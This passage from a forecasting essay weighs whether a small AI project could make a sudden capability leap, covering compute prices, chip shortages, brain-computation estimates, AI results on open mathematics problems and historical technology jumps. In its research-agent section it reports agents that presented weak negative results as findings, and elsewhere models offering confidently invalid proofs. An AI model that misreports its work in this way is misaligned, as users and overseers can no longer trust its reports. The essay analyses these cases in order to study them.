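The price of a fixed level of AI ability helps anticipate a leap mainly as a guide to running costs. A Redwood Research blog post estimates that the best models cost roughly 3 percent as much as a human on tasks so long that the models succeed only half the time, and that this percentage has not risen as models improved. Running costs are therefore unlikely to prevent the use of a system that can do the work. But the price reflects only what existing methods can do, so it does not account for an insight that no one has had yet.

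### What the largest projects use

According to *Our latest work*, Epoch AI's running list of its findings, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing power and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Anthropic's spending is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold.

Epoch's sales table adds up to about $60 billion in AI chips worldwide for the last quarter of 2025, and Anthropic's quarterly computing bill is a sixth of that. The comparison is rough, because the bill includes rent for older chips and the two figures are three quarters apart, but one company's computing costs are no longer small compared with the world's chip purchases.

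Anthropic's share of the world's AI computing capacity is probably growing, too. That capacity grew about 2.6-fold in a year, by Epoch's count. If Anthropic's spending grew fourfold over the same year, its share rose unless the price it pays per FLOP went up by more than half.

A frontier system is not affordable with today's methods. Developing a leading model costs billions of dollars, according to Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026), an essay on the AI industry in the second quarter of that year. Only five companies had been able to spend that much, and in the essay's view, three of them were not succeeding despite the expense.

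This growth cannot continue at the same speed for long. The essay reports a common expectation that AI will use most of the world's advanced chip manufacturing by 2030. After that, the biggest projects could expand only about as fast as chip factories can, so their lead in computing power over small projects would grow more slowly. Better methods would then account for more of the difference between projects.

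### How soon outsiders catch up

The time others take to match a leading AI system shows how widely the means of building one have spread. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that open models, which anyone can download and run, were about four months behind the frontier. In its review of 2025, it found that the best open models able to run on a consumer graphics card trailed the frontier by a year or less.

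Second Thoughts argues that short delays like these make the followers look closer to the leaders than they are. It puts Chinese developers, who make many of the leading open models, closer to eight months behind than the commonly cited three to six, because their models tend to do better on benchmarks than in real use. It also suggests that some developers use American models to generate training data, or concentrate on abilities that American models have shown to be possible, so if the leaders slowed down, the followers might too.

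A short delay is therefore ambiguous evidence about whether outsiders could make a leap. It shows that they have enough computing power to reproduce something a few months after it appears, but not that they could have developed it first. The delay would be no guide to the progress of a project following its own path outside LLMs.

### A human lifetime of learning

None of these measures shows how much computing power is enough. The human brain is a useful point of comparison because it is the only system known to learn to think creatively. One reader of Byrnes's essay estimated that a human lifetime involves roughly 3e23 FLOP of computation, which would cost about $200,000 in 2025 and perhaps $30,000 five years later.

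Epoch's chip prices can be used to check the first figure. A run of 3e23 FLOP that lasts 100 days needs about 3.5e16 FLOP a second. At the average performance per dollar at the end of 2025, and assuming 16-bit arithmetic, that takes about $400,000 worth of chips. The project would still own the chips afterwards and could do three such runs a year. If the chips reached only 40 percent of their rated speed, an illustrative assumption, the project would need about $1 million worth. Servers and electricity cost extra. The reader's estimate is a little optimistic for a buyer but is the right order of magnitude.

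The projection is also sound. If computing power per dollar grows 49 percent a year, computing power that costs $200,000 will cost about $27,000 five years later. The low and high ends of Epoch's interval for that growth rate give $43,000 and $16,000, and the slower trend from Epoch's older study gives $49,000.

Epoch estimates that xAI used about 5e26 FLOP to train Grok 4, released in 2025, which is one of the largest published figures for a training run. That is about 1,700 human lifetimes of computation and would cost more than $300 million at the reader's price. If Byrnes is right that his method would need only 2e22 FLOP, a training run would cost about $13,000 at the same price.

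The number of FLOP in a lifetime is far less certain than the price. Nobody knows how much arithmetic a computer would need to do the work of a brain, partly because nobody knows which details of the brain's cells matter. In a 2020 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith thought that 1e15 FLOP a second was more likely than not to be enough. Estimates from the brain's known mechanisms ran from about 1e13 to 1e17, and he gave less than a 10 percent chance that the true requirement exceeds 1e21. Thirty years is about a billion seconds, so the range looks like this at the reader's price:

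| Brain's rate (FLOP a second) | Thirty years of learning (FLOP) | Cost in 2025 | Cost five years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1e13 | 1e22 | $7,000 | $900 |
| 1e15 | 1e24 | $670,000 | $90,000 |
| 1e17 | 1e26 | $67 million | $9 million |
| 1e21 | 1e30 | $670 billion | $90 billion |

The reader's 3e23 FLOP corresponds to a brain that does about 3e14 FLOP a second for thirty years, which is towards the low end of the plausible range of 1e13 to 1e17. That range spans a factor of 10,000, and chips improving 49 percent a year would take 23 years to improve by that much.

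The yardstick may also understate the computing needed. It counts one successful run, while researchers would need many failed ones first. It assumes a method about as efficient as the brain's, and the first working version might be much less efficient. Greenblatt suggests it could need 1,000 times as much computing as a human lifetime, which would put the cost of the first success at around $200 million in 2025 and $27 million in 2030. Children also begin with a brain that evolution designed, although Byrnes would answer that the design has to fit into a small genome.

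The reader who proposed the comparison saw it as some reason to expect a new paradigm within ten years even if LLMs stall, because researchers can now afford many experiments at the scale of a human lifetime, and some much larger ones. The reader thought the comparison alone should not push anyone's probability above about 25 percent.

### Low prices and busy chips

Cheap computing power may still be hard to get. In the spring of 2026, Second Thoughts described a "compute crunch" in which the world's AI capacity doubled every seven months but demand grew faster. The main cause was the spread of AI agents, which work on a task for minutes or hours after a single request. A software engineer running several agents could easily use more tokens in a day than a casual chatbot user does in a year. Providers, Anthropic above all, tightened usage limits or started charging by use.

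People had expected AI chips to have a useful life of three to five years, but rents for the four-year-old H100, which had been falling, began to climb steeply. A memory shortage was also raising the prices of laptops and phones. One analyst cited in the essay expected AI to take most of the world's production of DRAM, the standard working memory of computers, in 2026 and 69 percent of it in 2027. In November 2026 Epoch still described the demand for AI chips as greater than the supply, even after the computing power of Google's shipments of its own chips had doubled in a single quarter to the equivalent of 2 million H100s.

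The shortage hurts small projects much less than developers who need hundreds of thousands of chips at once. An H100 does about 1e15 FLOP a second, so 3e23 FLOP takes about 83,000 chip-hours, or 100 chips for five weeks. The reader's $200,000 implies a rent of about $2.40 per chip-hour. If the rent doubled, the run would cost $400,000, which a project that could pay $200,000 could usually also pay.

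Computing power would matter after the breakthrough, when the project wanted to run its system on as many chips as it could get. Most good chips are already in use, and large companies have reserved much of the capacity still to come. Second Thoughts notes that OpenAI's earlier deals may secure it plenty of computing power for the next few years. Unless it stole computing power, a newcomer would have to outbid the present users or persuade the owners to break contracts, which would take time and attract attention. A large developer with the same idea could switch its own data centres to the new system. A chip shortage therefore makes a leap harder for a small project but does little to stop a big one.

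### Whether using up the chips prevents a leap

The chip shortage looks like good news to people who want the smartest AI to use a large part of the world's computing power at all times, so that no spare machines are available when a breakthrough comes. AI would then grow only as fast as people build more chips. On this view, it is safer to push AI forward early, while chips are scarce, than to wait until they are plentiful.

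The recent past gives this some support. According to Second Thoughts, the LLM boom fed on an overhang. Before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, factories were making nearly 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for video games. They could easily shift to AI chips, and developers had huge amounts of digital text to train on. Several companies used up this overhang in parallel over a period of years. But no LLM developer found a method that made existing chips a thousand times more useful in one step, so the boom is evidence about a different kind of overhang from the one in the cheap-leap scenario.

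Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, used the argument in 2023 as a reason to move fast. Yudkowsky and Soares reply on the If Anyone Builds It website that he later rushed to build far more computing hardware, which defeated the purpose of using up the old stock early. This is a fair complaint about Altman, but it doesn't refute the argument.

Their main answer is that ability has thresholds. Even if the smartest AI needed a large fraction of the world's chips to run, it might be clever enough to find better algorithms or chip designs. Soon afterwards, the same hardware could run a thousand AI systems that are smarter and much faster than people. Filling the world's data centres with AI only delays this until one system passes the threshold. They point to the brain as evidence that there is room for such improvement. A human body runs on about as much power as a large light bulb, while a one-gigawatt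 data centre uses as much as ten million human bodies.

They add that training leaves an overhang, because the chips it used become available when it ends. AI Impacts' objection to the argument from copying also applies here if the previous month's slightly weaker system was already running on most of the world's other machines.

If a new method is far more efficient, however, it does not matter whether existing chips are busy, because their owners can replace the software overnight. The method's effect depends on the number of chips multiplied by the gain in efficiency. Developers who build more data centres to meet today's demand therefore increase the number of chips that a later method could use.

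The stock of AI chips is already large. The chips sold in the last quarter of 2025 could together do about 5e21 FLOP a second at their rated speed. If a brain does 1e15 FLOP a second and the new method needed the same amount, those chips could run about 5 million copies at human speed. If a brain does 1e17, they could run 50,000, and if it does 1e13, 500 million. FLOP counts can mislead, since running AI also depends heavily on memory and on the links between chips. Epoch AI built an index that includes both and found that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity alone grew 2.6-fold. In an October 2026 article, Epoch AI concluded that the computing power now being built could support more AI agents than the United States has workers.

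Heavy use of computing power removes the overhang for today's methods, so nobody can make a leap by running an existing kind of system on idle machines. But it offers almost no protection against a leap that comes from finding a missing insight, which is the case the two warning signs are about.

### Whether the sign is present

The price of a FLOP, compared with the computation in a human lifetime of learning, is the most useful of these measures for detecting the conditions for an affordable leap. The other three mostly describe today's paradigm. A workable rule is that the sign is present when many independent projects can each pay for several training runs on the scale of a human lifetime. For example, if the limit were $1 million per run, a project with $10 million for computing power could try ten times.

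By this rule, the sign is present if the brain does 1e15 FLOP a second or less. At that rate, the price of a lifetime of brain computation fell below $1 million in about 2024. At the reader's lower figure, it did so around 2020, give or take a year. Many projects have the money, since Second Thoughts counts hundreds of AI startups that have raised $100 million or more. Higher computing rents in 2026 do not change the answer, because even if they doubled the price, a 3e23 FLOP run would stay well under $1 million and a 1e24 FLOP run would be only somewhat above it.

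If the brain does 1e17 FLOP a second, the sign is not yet present. A run costs about $67 million, which would fall to $1 million between 2033 and 2039 at Epoch's range of growth rates. If the brain does 1e21 FLOP a second, the sign will be absent for the foreseeable future. But the sign is probably present now, because Carlsmith thought 1e15 FLOP a second was more likely than not to be enough.

If this warning sign is already present, it will stay present unless a war or another disaster makes chips many times more expensive. A sign that has been present since about 2024 and may last for decades does little to help anyone tell a dangerous year from a safe one.

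## Failure to think creatively as a warning sign

The second warning sign, the failure to build AI that thinks creatively, has to indicate when a leap might come, because cheap computing power cannot. That failure can end within months, unlike low chip prices, and in mathematics it mostly ended in 2026.

### What counts as creative thinking

A forecaster can use this sign only if two people would usually agree on whether a given result was creative. A workable definition has three conditions. The idea must be new to the world, not just to the system that produced it. It must be correct or, in engineering, it must work. It must also be out of reach of both recall, which means repeating something from the training material, and routine search, which means automatically checking every candidate on a list that somebody could have written beforehand.

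The condition about newness matters because people have already mistaken recall for discovery. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that in October 2025 Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice president of science, claimed GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. GPT-5 had actually found old solutions that the keeper of the list did not know about. AI tools have since helped move about 100 Erdős problems into the "solved" column, according to Scientific American, and most of that help was a better kind of literature search, which is useful but contains no new ideas.

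Correctness matters because LLMs write convincing but invalid proofs. First Proof tests models on research problems that mathematicians have solved but not published. Mohammed Abouzaid, a Stanford mathematician on the team, told Scientific American that they wanted problems that would take some originality and more than a mixture of standard techniques. In the first round, public models including GPT 5.2 Pro confidently offered proofs for all ten problems, but only two held up under expert review, according to The Sociable.

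In *The Creative Mind* (1990), the philosopher Margaret Boden distinguished three ways of having new ideas. People can combine familiar ideas that nobody had put together. They can explore a space of ideas whose rules are fixed, as a composer does when writing a new fugue. Or they can transform the space by changing one of its rules, which allows ideas that were impossible before. Mathematicians did this when they dropped Euclid's assumption about parallel lines and got new kinds of geometry.

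This warning sign should cover combination and exploration as well as transformation. If Hanson is right that most innovation consists of thousands of small insights, a system that combined and explored ideas much faster than everyone else could out-innovate the world without ever changing a rule. Transformations are also hard to recognise when they happen, so observers who waited for one could still be reporting failure while a leap was under way. Which of the three kinds of creativity a system still lacks is separate information.

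### Why lasting failure suggests a missing insight

If a skill improves steadily with computing power, a system that lacks it may just be too small. If the skill instead depends on a missing insight, scores should stay near zero even as training runs grow many times larger, whichever company does the training. Grok 4 took about 25 times as much computing power to train as GPT-4, so a lack of creative thinking in both would be some reason to suspect that the method is missing something.

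The evidence is weaker than it looks, because a very low success rate can rise for a long time before anyone sees a success. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a small system has a 1 percent chance of solving each of 68 hard problems, and that the chance doubles with every tenfold increase in the computing power used for training. The small system fails on all 68 about half the time. A system trained with 25 times as much computing power has about a 2.6 percent chance per problem and still fails on all 68 about one time in six. Both systems would fail on every problem about 8 percent of the time, even though neither lacked any insight.

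There are other explanations for failure as well, and each predicts something different:

| Explanation | What observers should see |
|---|---|
| A missing insight | Failure persists across developers, budgets and tools, even as training runs grow |
| Poor prompting or tools | An existing model succeeds once somebody asks properly or gives it better software |
| Too little training on the skill | Success comes first where developers can train heavily, and lags elsewhere |
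| A test that measures something else | Scores change a lot when the format changes and the task does not |

Prompting explains some failures to think creatively. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that its unreleased model Astra had solved ten open problems. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, pointed out that two earlier models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable, then proved one of the same results in their ordinary chat interfaces. He thinks the obstacle is often just that nobody has asked the right question. But the earlier models had a large hint, because they knew the problem had a solution.

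Prompting does not explain every failure to think creatively. The computer scientist Henry Yuen proved part of a theorem about quantum games in 2016 and left the rest open. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, he writes that GPT-5.5 made little progress when he tried it on the open part, and that about a month later OpenAI had a proof from a newer system.

Training probably matters more. Developers improve LLMs with reinforcement learning, in which the model tries a task many times and training strengthens whatever led to success. This works best where a computer can check the answer, as in programming and mathematics. Nobody has a comparable check for whether a research question is worth asking. If this is the main reason LLMs fail to think creatively, creative results should appear in mathematics well before research that needs judgment, which is roughly what happened in 2026.

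### Open problems in mathematics

*FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, presents the most careful test, a benchmark of 68 open conjectures. Thomas Bloom, who maintains the website that lists Erdős's problems, chose them from 652 open ones, taking only those whose solution by a human would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. Each conjecture is written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. A model has to prove the conjecture or its negation without human help or internet access. It gets one attempt per conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours.

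A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 conjectures. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. The difference doesn't look like luck. In repeated runs, Astra solved one of the two conjectures in all six attempts and the other in all four, while the other models all failed on both.

Epoch AI's researchers spent over $220,000 on further attempts with Astra, which raised the total slightly, to 5 of the 68 conjectures. They made 172 attempts on 56 of the remaining 63, trying each two to five times, and all failed. A low score does not always mean a lack of ideas, since a model may find a correct argument and then fail to write it in Lean. For this reason, Adamczewski and Bloom think their scores may substantially understate mathematical ability.

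One of the five solutions disproved a 1931 conjecture that Erdős called perhaps his first serious problem. Another showed that certain infinite graphs (networks of points and links) do not exist, although Erdős and two colleagues had suspected that they did. The six solutions to this second problem used three different arguments, which would be odd if the model were repeating something from its training data.

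By 29 October 2026, 17 of the 68 problems had been solved, with or without AI, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a web page that tracks them. Many of the solutions came from OpenAI, whose attempts were not subject to the benchmark's limits, so the increase from 2 to 17 is not a like-for-like gain. It does show that failed attempts in September were a poor guide to which problems AI could solve in October.

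#### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts about 372 open problems, written by an internal model that it has not released. It had given the model about 4,000 problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reviewed the release four days later. OpenAI claims full solutions for 63 percent of the 372 (about 234, or roughly 6 percent of the problems posed) and special cases for another 27 percent.

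The average result took about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, which Leech and colleagues very roughly price at $100 to $1,000. If each failed attempt cost as much as a successful one, each published result cost about $1,000 to $11,000. Adamczewski and Bloom estimate about $10,000 per solution for their own benchmark, which is at the upper end of this range.

These costs also bear on the definition, because Leech and colleagues argue that three hours of computing rules out huge swarms of agents. They also found that only 78 of the 372 results are counterexamples, which a computer can sometimes find by trying many cases. Most are general proofs, which can't be found this way.

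Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* reports that OpenAI withdrew the three within a day of the release. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that OpenAI also revised 14 others. These 17 are about 2 percent of the total, but the error rate may be higher because experts had not read all the manuscripts.

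About 42 percent of the 372 results came with a complete Lean proof. Lean can confirm that a proof is valid, but a person still has to check that the formal statement matches the problem as mathematicians understand it. When Leech and colleagues wrote, nobody had done this for the whole release.

This gap has already caused trouble. In September OpenAI claimed to have solved the Navier-Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that carries a million-dollar prize. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge showed that OpenAI's Lean proof does not match the accompanying paper. Hansen thinks the Lean version probably solves the problem by a different argument. OpenAI says its models may have found two proofs.

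Some of the papers are also very hard to read. In ACS's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician writes that a senior colleague looked up one of his favourite problems and found the paper so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away.

On 26 October OpenAI claimed three more results and published proofs of two, with Lean versions. One extends the Kakeya conjecture, about turning a needle in the smallest possible space, to every dimension. The other disproves the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how fast computers can solve certain problems. Russell Impagliazzo, Ramamohan Paturi and Ryan Williams will lead the checking of the second proof, according to Dir.bg's *OpenAI твърди, че AI модели са решили трудни задачи в математиката* (2026). The third result concerns the theory behind particle physics.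 OpenAI is keeping the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of physicists reviews it, so the claim can't yet be used as evidence.

#### How original the proofs are

The most thoroughly checked of the major results concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how evenly prime numbers are spread. According to the Riemann Hypothesis, all the relevant zeros lie on the centre line of a vertical strip. Until October, nobody could exclude them from any band of fixed width, however thin. The model's 199-page proof excludes them from a quarter of the strip. Somebody outside OpenAI has replicated the Lean version of the proof, and the formal statement is nine lines long, which leaves little room for errors in translating the theorem into Lean. According to The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* (2026), the mathematician Alex Kontorovich said that a human would get "an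 instant Fields Medal" for such a proof.

Its originality is harder to judge. Leech and colleagues note that the manuscript contains a new sieve, a technique for counting numbers with certain properties, but presents its main contribution as making two existing methods compatible. The mathematician Frank Calegari wrote that nobody had imagined proving this much without also proving the full hypothesis. In Boden's terms this is combination, though of a kind that specialists had missed. OpenAI says the result did not come from its standard procedure, so it may have taken far more than three hours' worth of computing.

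Many of the other successes also combine existing ideas. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Quanta Magazine called the proof innovative because it used ideas from a distant branch of mathematics that nobody had successfully applied to the problem. People improved the result within weeks, and related techniques soon solved other important problems. Yuen similarly says that the proof that finished his theorem starts where his paper stopped and uses techniques that specialists in two other fields probably know between them.

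The claimed answer to a version of Hilbert's tenth problem may be the nearest thing to a transformation. The question is whether any algorithm can tell, for every equation built from whole numbers, unknowns, additions and multiplications, whether it has a solution in fractions. Mathematicians had been stuck because they could not find a certain kind of formula that picks out the whole numbers from among the fractions. The model's proof does not need one. Finding another route is still exploration unless it lets people ask questions they could not ask before, and it is too early to know whether this one does. The proof also depends on two other new results that experts have not confirmed.

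Adamczewski and Bloom warn that even a famous open problem may be solved by a small adjustment of known methods that everyone had missed, and that experts need time to tell a significant new idea from repackaged work. The warning is fair for any single proof but weaker across hundreds of problems, because specialists had looked for the missed adjustments and could not find them.

The remaining doubt is how much humans helped. OpenAI says that a single agent produced almost all of the October results from a single prompt, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). But Leech and colleagues found prompts for only ten of the proofs, so outsiders cannot check whether the other prompts contained useful hints. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who had been working on Navier-Stokes themselves, allege that OpenAI used their data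 and ideas, which OpenAI denies. The benchmark results do not have this problem, since Epoch AI ran the models itself with a fixed prompt and published the setup.

### New games and open-ended research

Mathematical problems are stated precisely, but ARC-AGI-3 puts a system into small game-like environments with no instructions, so it has to work out the rules and the goal by acting. People can solve all of the environments. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, it reported that the best frontier model scored about 0.5 percent. In September, the foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent, with the same standard software used for every developer's model.

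OpenAI advertises a score of 99.9 percent in *GPT-6 Astra*. The Foundation obtained that figure on the same day, using software features that OpenAI had designed to help its model manage what it remembers. These features raised the model's score by 37 points, so 62.7 percent was not its limit. Some of the rise since March surely comes from the model itself, because the standard setup leaves out those features.

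ARC-AGI-3 is only partial evidence about creative thinking. A system that works out an unfamiliar game discovers something new to it but already known to the game's designers. This skill is probably necessary for creative work in unfamiliar territory, so scores that stayed near zero would have been good evidence of a missing ingredient, but scores did not stay there.

Failure persisted longest in open-ended research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave the central question of each of two unpublished AI papers to an agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. The agents had six days, $3,000 to spend on using the model, additional computing power for experiments, and web access. Each paper's authors then graded the result as they would a conference submission.

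The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the authors firmly rejected both papers, giving them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. One paper got 3 out of 4 for originality and the other got 2 out of 4, and neither paper scored higher on anything else. The agents proposed directions close to those of the human authors. They then tested the ideas on small or artificial datasets, dropped them, and presented weak negative results as findings.

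The later failures look more like poor judgment than a shortage of ideas. The agents had other AI systems review their drafts dozens of times, and none of the reviews recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of redesigning the study. Both agents gave up their most ambitious goals in the first ten hours and finished with time left and less than half of their budget spent. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software and saw nearly all the same failures, so the choice of tools probably doesn't fully explain them.

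Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew an AI had written what they were reading and might have preferred their own approach. The models tested are a more serious limitation, because Astra and others have since replaced them, and GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra got very different results in mathematics. Kirgis and colleagues plan a larger study with newer models.

Older controlled studies show why asking people whether an idea seems new is not enough. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto had specialists in language technology rate research ideas without knowing who had written them. The specialists rated an LLM's ideas as more novel than human experts' ideas, but slightly less feasible. For a follow-up, *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), 43 researchers each spent more than 100 hours carrying out one idea. After seeing the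 results, reviewers lowered their scores for the LLM's ideas more than for the human ones, including on novelty.

In *All That Glitters is Not Novel* (2025), Tarun Gupta and Danish Pruthi asked 13 experts to look for the sources of 50 research documents written by AI. The experts judged that 24 percent paraphrased or borrowed heavily from existing work. The models in these studies are now old, but an LLM can still easily produce ideas that look new, so a test of creativity has to include a literature search and an attempt to make the ideas work.

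There is less evidence from laboratory science. Anthropic said in September 2026 that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. According to The New York Times article *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a research group in Copenhagen says it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. Unless someone can separate the model's contribution from the group's, the case does not meet the condition that the idea be new to the world.

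### Whether language models lack an ingredient

To support his claim that LLMs lack a simple core of intelligence, Byrnes says in *Foom & Doom 1* that no existing AI can write a business plan, found a company and take it to a billion dollars a year in revenue without human intervention. He does not expect any later LLM to do so either, whatever software or extra training its developers add. He says that if people were like current AI, they would need angels to step in repeatedly, assign tasks and keep the project on track. Yann LeCun, who helped pioneer the methods behind modern AI, also thinks that LLMs will not reach human-level intelligence.

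The October proofs do not refute this view, because each problem was fully stated in advance, like a task assigned by one of Byrnes's angels. Adamczewski and Bloom make a related point about their own benchmark, which tests solving problems but not finding them. They quote the mathematician Daniel Litt, who finds it harder to discover what the crucial intermediate statements should be than to prove them. But long proofs also require some of this discovery. If OpenAI's account of its prompts is accurate, a 199-page argument contains many intermediate statements that no human supplied.

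The proofs weaken one of Byrnes's supporting arguments. He used the Riemann Hypothesis to show that a simple idea can go undiscovered for a very long time despite a large reward. The hypothesis is still an example of this. But a company working in the paradigm he thinks is a dead end made the largest step in many years towards proving the hypothesis, and did so by combining existing methods. A system that could try many combinations quickly solved problems that people had long failed to solve.

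The laboratories cite the speed of improvement as evidence that no ingredient is missing. OpenAI went from an embarrassing claim about Erdős problems in October 2025 to hundreds of results, many with machine-checked proofs, a year later. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, OpenAI's paper on the August results, says that staff helped prepare the manuscripts but that OpenAI's system generated the mathematical arguments. Rapid gains are good evidence that the systems don't lack an ingredient without which scores would stay at zero. They are weaker evidence that nothing is missing in other areas, because the fastest gains have come where results are easiest to check.

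A "bear case" for LLMs, published online in early 2025, made this distinction beforehand. Its author expected reinforcement learning to make LLMs reliable tools for particular tasks, but not to make them good outside areas where checking is easy. The author also expected that no known way of improving LLMs would lead to AGI, which would need a few more insights and probably arrive in the 2030s. Any inventions would come from people making clever use of automated search, not from AI models working alone. Several readers put the probability of this overall picture at 60 to 80 percent.

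The forecast has a mixed record. Its prediction about inventions now looks wrong in mathematics, if OpenAI's account of its prompts is even roughly right. Its prediction about easily checked areas fits what Kirgis and colleagues found in mid-2026. Whether AGI needs further insights is still open. The author also expected rival views to lose most of their support by the end of 2025, which did not happen. To the author's credit, the forecast made an explicit exception for AI solving mathematics, which it said could have unpredictable consequences.

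One reader replied that programming and mathematics are both easy to check and central to building AI, which matters more for a leap than how accurate the forecast was. A new way of training AI is also fairly easy to check, since a researcher can run it and measure the result. Kirgis and colleagues list several narrow, easily checked tasks in which AI agents have already beaten human experts, such as speeding up the training of a small language model. So LLMs might help somebody find a missing insight even if they lack it themselves. Byrnes expects them to be no more than helpful tools in that search, but says he would not much care if they made the discovery alone, because the danger he describes begins afterward.

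### How the sign reads in late 2026

This warning sign is fading unevenly. AI systems no longer fail to think creatively on well-defined problems whose answers a computer can check. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on such problems under controlled conditions in September 2026, and the October proofs removed most of the remaining doubt. In research where the system has to choose the approach, notice that it is failing and start again, the last careful test still found failure, but it used models that are no longer the best. We can't yet tell whether AI still fails at transformations in Boden's sense, because people will need years to decide whether any of the new proofs is one.

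The end of AI's failure in mathematics looks more like steady improvement that passed a visible threshold than the discovery of a single missing idea. The success came over several months to OpenAI, one of the richest developers, and its unit distance proof of May 2026 did not make it more powerful than its rivals combined. Under the two-sign argument, one would expect a small project to have found the missing insight and pulled away from everybody else.

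The sign should also be limited to systems that a small project could afford to train. Such a project cannot train Astra, so Astra's success does not show that creative thinking has become cheap. If Byrnes is right, somebody may still discover a way to train a creative system on a small project's budget. No developer has announced such a system, so this narrower sign is fully present, though the success of expensive LLMs makes it easy to overlook.

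A larger version of the study by Kirgis and colleagues could settle how to interpret this failure in LLMs. It would need perhaps twenty unpublished research questions, the best current models, and graders who judge AI and human papers without knowing which are which. If the AI papers passed about as often as the human ones, LLMs would no longer be failing to think creatively in research either. If the same kinds of failure persisted through two more generations of models, with ten times the computing power and several sets of tools, a missing ingredient would become the most likely explanation.

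No experiment of this kind can settle the narrower reading in time to give a warning. Under that reading, the failure would end only when someone trained a creative system on a small budget, and they would already have the means to attempt a leap.

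## Past leaps and what preceded them

If the two-sign argument is right, past sudden advances by small teams should have followed periods when the means were cheap and everyone kept failing. We can test this against the history of technology, which also gives a rough idea of how often sudden advances happen.

### How often technologies jump

The largest search for sudden advances is AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group last substantially updated in 2020. The researchers gathered candidates, such as the cotton gin, from their own knowledge, online searches and other people's suggestions. For each candidate they chose measures with usable historical data, such as pounds of cotton ginned per person per day. They then decided whether past progress looked linear or exponential, extended that trend, and counted how many years ahead of it each new record arrived.

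One study examined 38 trends in 21 areas, from bridges and books to particle accelerators. Because some trends were too short or noisy to extend with confidence, it also includes a judgment of whether each jump fell clearly outside the earlier trend.

| Kind of jump | Trends with at least one (of 38) | Jumps in total |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10 years of past progress | 20 | 88 |
| More than 100 years | 15 | 39 |
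| More than 10 years and clearly outside the trend | 16 | 20 |
| More than 100 years and clearly outside the trend | 12 | 14 |

Ten events produced the 14 jumps in the last row. The researchers chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so they treat their rates as a loose upper bound for similar technologies.

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Katja Grace, 2020) gives two base rates for large, clear jumps. A trend had about a 0.1 percent chance of such a jump per year, or about 3 percent over thirty years, but these jumps made up about 14 percent of all the progress in the trends. The annual rate is a good starting point for estimating the chance of a leap in AI next year, while the 14 percent figure is better for estimating whether AI will pass some important level in a leap or by small steps, whenever it does so.

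Jumps also depend on what people measure. The steamship Great Eastern, which weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, was around 400 years ahead of an exponential trend. But warships of the time were growing along an even steeper curve, and on that curve the Great Eastern was only 11 to 13 years early. Single features of products, such as the size of a ship, had 4.6 jumps per trend, against 0.7 for everything else. Measures closer to a technology's main purpose jumped less. That is mildly reassuring about AI, since thousands of people are working directly on its general ability, but Grace leaves open whether concentrated effort makes progress smoother.

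In 14 of the 15 trends where the rate of progress changed sharply, at least one change coincided with a discontinuity. Grace warns that this was a quick observation that needs checking.

AI Impacts concluded that no argument it had seen justified putting the chance of a large discontinuity in AI above the "extremely low" base rate for all technologies, though it called the question open. It made that judgment before finishing its search for past discontinuities, when it had verified about five cases. Afterwards, Grace wrote that discontinuities were more common than she had thought, though still not that common. The study's two AI trends, chess and image recognition, had no jump of more than ten years' worth of progress.

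### Fifty technologies from a list

Nuño Sempere tried to avoid the bias in AI Impacts' choice of trends by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list of histories of technology, whose editors had presumably not been thinking about discontinuities. He read briefly about each one and judged whether its progress had ever jumped. He answered yes for 19, maybe for 13 and probably not for 18. He thought 12 of the technologies, or 24 percent, had made a big jump.

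Sempere guessed that only a third of the big jumps he identified would pass AI Impacts' tests, so he estimated that 8 percent of technologies, or roughly one in ten, have a large, clear jump. For a technology that has such a jump, he put the chance of it happening in a given year at about 1 percent. That makes the yearly chance 0.1 percent for any given technology, which matches Grace's figure. For AI he raised the estimate to 30 percent, mostly on intuition.

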